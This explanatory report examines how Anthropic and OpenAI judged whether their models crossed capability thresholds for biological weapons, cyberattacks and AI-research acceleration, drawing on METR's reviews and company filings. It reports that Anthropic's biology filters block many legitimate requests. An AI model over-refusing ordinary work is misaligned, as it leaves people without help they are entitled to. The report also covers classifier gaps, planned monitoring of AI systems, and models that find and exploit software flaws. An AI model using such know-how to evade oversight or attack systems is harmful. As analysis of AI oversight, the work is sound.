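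The cost of a miss is even more uncertain. It depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, whether they could use another model instead, and how much damage they would do. Each estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten, and no one could prove it. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $100 million. If a miss would cost $1.9 billion, the developer should add safeguards once there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. If a miss would cost about $100 billion, which is far less than COVID-19 cost the world, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and nearly every leading model would need the safeguards.

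People also disagree about whose costs to count. In the same example, lawsuits and lost customers might cost the developer only $400 million of the $1.9 billion. If it considers only its own losses, it will act only when the probability reaches 20% (100/(100 + 400)), four times the probability that would justify action for society as a whole. It could make this choice while being honest about the evidence. Legal liability for the full damage would remove this difference, but only if the company could afford to pay.

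Safeguards also differ in cost, so no single probability is right for all of them. With a possible loss of $1.9 billion, a developer should pay $10 million for closer monitoring if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 0.5%, but should give up $1 billion by withholding the model only if that chance is above about 34%. These figures assume that either measure would prevent all the damage. If monitoring would prevent only a tenth of it, the probability needed to justify monitoring rises to 5%.

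## How developers have judged whether a threshold was crossed

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each put stronger safeguards on a model without concluding that it had crossed a capability threshold. They made precautionary designations, treating the model as past the threshold because the evidence couldn't rule it out. Anthropic did this in May with Claude Opus 4. In one of its trials, people planned how they would obtain a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 was definitely past its threshold for such weapons, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system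 could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm.

Neither company claimed much about what its model could do, so later results can hardly prove either wrong. In a laboratory trial that summer, Hong and colleagues found no clear advantage for novices with AI models, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful one. Even a small chance that the ability exists can justify safeguards if missing it would be much worse than a false alarm.

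### OpenAI and cyberattacks

OpenAI began the same way with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, before releasing the model, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* made the much stronger claim that Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level.

A developer might move from one claim to the other because it has new test results or because it has changed its mind about old ones, and outsiders can't tell which from the label alone. OpenAI also had evidence from outside its tests, the July attack in which its models broke into Hugging Face. But that attack came before both announcements, so it could explain the change only if OpenAI learned more about it between the two.

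Outsiders can compare OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Cyber more closely with the wording of the threshold. CNA reports that OpenAI rated this model Critical on 5 November, after rating GPT-5.6 Cyber only High. OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. They also sent Linux kernel developers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. These were in addition to the working exploits for 948 kernel flaws mentioned earlier.

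One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Firefox and the Linux kernel are both hardened, and Mozilla classified the Firefox flaws, so OpenAI wasn't the only judge of how serious they were. Of the 948 kernel flaws, 360 were already known. The exploits for those are evidence only that the model can write exploits, while the other 588 are evidence that it can also discover flaws.

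Two parts of the definition still depend on OpenAI's judgement. The definition refers to "many" systems, but the exploits covered only two programs. OpenAI also said the model "helped" to develop them, which leaves open how much its researchers contributed. They might only have started the model and checked its results, or they might have chosen promising parts of the code and helped the model when it got stuck. The rating is therefore an inference from the tests, and the counts alone don't establish it. It still seems reasonable, since a model that can help develop exploits for two of the most heavily tested programs in the world can probably do the same for others.

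The rating also probably caused OpenAI little inconvenience. The company built GPT-6 Cyber for vetted security professionals, who want a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, and it planned to restrict access anyway. Its rating of Astra is better evidence that it will apply the label when doing so is inconvenient, because Astra was a general model also meant for ordinary customers.

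### Anthropic and new biological weapons

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Most of the evidence comes from the expert exercises described earlier. Mythos 5.2 saved the teams using it a lot of time, but CB-2 concerns rare expertise more than speed. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at the scientific judgement that makes a world-leading specialist valuable.

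So the conclusion fits the wording of the threshold fairly well, but it is less secure than the low scores make it seem, because a 3 is hard to interpret without a comparison. If leading specialists working without AI for the same 16 hours would also score 3, the result doesn't show that the model falls short of them.

The main objection is that Anthropic didn't say in advance what result would show that the model was past CB-2, or what result would rule this out. After the exercises, a reader can emphasise the feasibility scores and find the model safe, or emphasise the time saved and find it alarming. If evaluators use five independent measures on a model that has crossed a threshold, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that it hasn't, the chance that at least one is falsely reassuring is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A company that chose its evidence afterwards would usually have a reassuring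 result to cite, even if it chose in good faith. A critic would be just as likely to have an alarming result to cite if the model hadn't crossed the threshold and each measure had a 20% chance of giving a false alarm.

Anthropic could reduce this problem without changing its policy. For example, it could announce before the next exercise that it will treat a model as past CB-2 if graders who don't know which team used the model give that team's plans a median feasibility score of 6. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but the company could not change it after seeing the scores.

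Anthropic already filters dangerous biology requests, so the model would have some protection even if the verdict on CB-2 were wrong. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the filters in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprints. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. He admitted that the filters also block so many legitimate requests that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their more permissive models.

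Filters can fail without anyone noticing. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The company had missed the gap at the time and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. During those months, it could have judged its models' capabilities correctly and still underestimated the danger.

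### A threshold for the speed of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a less direct danger. If AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has tested for them or prepared safeguards.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold under Anthropic's policy. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which the company's models improve.

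Under the policy, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

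Earlier versions were vaguer. In March 2025, Anthropic planned to add protections if a model could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers or speed up development too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. By April 2026, the policy was at version 3.1. hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models* summarises the second route in that version as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling, caused by automating AI research.

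Later revisions made the threshold more precise and, read literally, easier to meet in one respect. Suppose a company doubles its pace, with AI accounting for 80% of the increase and new staff for the rest. AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, so automation alone wouldn't have doubled it. The company could still meet the later wording, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. However, the comparison with the fastest earlier progress can make a doubling harder to reach.

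### Anthropic's verdicts from February to August 2026

In its first risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion for other reasons, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

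Tests were even less useful for the next major model. According to hugobowne's notes, Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every automated research task in April, so Anthropic could no longer use those tasks to show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. Even if they were a random sample and had all given the same answer, up to 15% of the staff could have disagreed. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

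Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. According to rud.is, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident because its best tests had saturated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration and had an internal model, apparently stronger than Mythos, that it did not plan to release. Anthropic said publicly that leading indicators, which show a change in research before benchmark scores do, suggested that research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2.

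The company was less certain in the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. The company also considered it "plausible" that the overall acceleration exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

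That suggestion is fair. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3 and was equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be a 46% chance that the true value was above 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high lowers that chance, but hardly enough for a cautious developer to ignore it. Readers could easily have taken "less than 2", though literally true, to mean that the company was comfortably below the threshold.

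In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. METR can hold both views because it treats the threshold as an early warning, which a developer should reach before the danger becomes severe. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's stronger complaint, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

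### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR also carried out a wider investigation at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff studied internal data on training, computing power and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's assessment, explains why they had not expected to find much acceleration. Research tends to bring diminishing returns, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

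Most of the METR staff involved nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were close to 1.3 times or 3 times. Their best public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index began to grow 1.9 times as fast as before.

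| Source | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| A leading indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's analysis of index scores, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The estimates come from different data, so they don't form a steady trend. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express identifies these as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased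 models make that reading hard to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it considers this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

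Anthropic's staff report much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Experiments still take time, for example, and each new improvement may be harder to find than the last.

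A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose the pace of progress is *u*^*a*, where *u* is the gain in productivity and *a* measures how much of that gain carries over to progress. The values of *a* below are illustrative.

| *a* | Pace if staff are 4 times as productive | Pace if staff are 12 times as productive | Productivity gain needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 32 times |
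| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4 times |

An answer of 12 can therefore mean that Anthropic is well short of the threshold or far past it. According to hugobowne's notes on the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic thinks a fourfold productivity gain does not double the pace, which implies that *a* is below 0.5.

The index gives a more precise number, but the threshold of 2 still lies inside its 95% interval. METR also compared recent growth with Anthropic's earlier growth as a whole, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress the company made without significant help from AI. If that progress had been 20% faster than the earlier average, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. However, METR lists signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, in which case an average since October 2025 would understate the current pace.

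### The system card and the filing

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace its research staff. On 10 November, the company amended its prospectus, the document for investors in its planned sale of shares. There it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

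Zinner, who quotes both documents, points out that the two statements can both be true because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's progress from one model to the next. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows Anthropic to meet the threshold before any of its models does. For example, the company could consistently make both statements if it thought it was moving at 1.8 times its old pace and expected its next models to raise that to 2.3.

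Developers also have a good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark scores measure the results of research that is already finished. Suppose a company's pace of progress rises steadily over a year to three times its old level. At the end of the year, the company would observe a doubling, because its average pace over the year was twice the old rate. But its pace had already doubled by the middle of the year and has now tripled, so a company that waited for the annual figure would detect the doubling six months late.

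In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the amended filing, the company also said it might soon meet the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Anthropic dropped the statement about current models in its amendment of 10 November.

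### What critics say about the decision

Some critics think Anthropic reached the threshold earlier than it admitted. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in early November that the company already seemed to have crossed it, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. Her view is reasonable if 1.9 is close enough to 2 and the earlier average is the right baseline. Someone who uses the stricter baseline of Anthropic's fastest earlier progress could conclude the opposite from the same figures.

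Others object that the public can't check the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Zinner, the removed evidence included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic later based its own determination. The filing doesn't specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who didn't follow the share sale could easily have missed the decision.

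Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR's report on 5 November, before the determination. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would both help other developers go faster and reveal commercial secrets. He said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under its policy.

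His argument is strongest for technical details that another company could copy, and weaker for a forecast of only how fast scores will rise. Anthropic could publish such a forecast for the next six months without explaining how it expects to achieve it, and outsiders could later compare it with the results. A competitor would learn something about Anthropic's expectations but not which experiments to run. thezvi proposes that Congress subpoena the full METR report, which would let lawmakers examine the evidence without publishing all of it.

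Critics also disagree with Anthropic about what should follow. Its policy doesn't require it to stop at this threshold. The company plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans more security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. Calvin criticised the company for giving up its earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

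For people worried about the pace of research, that dispute matters more than whether the true number is 1.9 or 2.1. If crossing the threshold leads mainly to monitoring and reports, a false alarm does little harm, and Anthropic had good reason to declare the threshold met in August, when it already thought this plausible. If crossing it had meant a pause, the company would have had a much stronger incentive to dispute the baseline.

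### How much rested on tests

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Cyber depended on tests more than Anthropic's two decisions did. An exploit either works or fails, and the makers of the affected software can confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI still had to judge whether success on a few programs would carry over to many, and whether the model needed help from OpenAI's researchers.

Anthropic's decision on CB-2 also used test results, but most of them were expert opinions about written plans. Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been crossed. This is harder to support than a positive finding, because poor plans might reflect too little time, a badly chosen task or inexperienced users. Anthropic had to judge that none of these explained the low scores, and then decide how good a plan would have to be to match a leading expert's work.

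The decision on AI research depended most on judgement, although its threshold is the only one of the three that includes a number. Anthropic had to choose a measure of progress, estimate how fast that measure would have improved without AI, separate the effect of AI from other causes, and make forecasts about models it had not finished. METR could examine much of the evidence itself but still couldn't determine whether the pace had doubled. A numerical threshold makes the decision easier to test only if evaluators can measure the quantity accurately.
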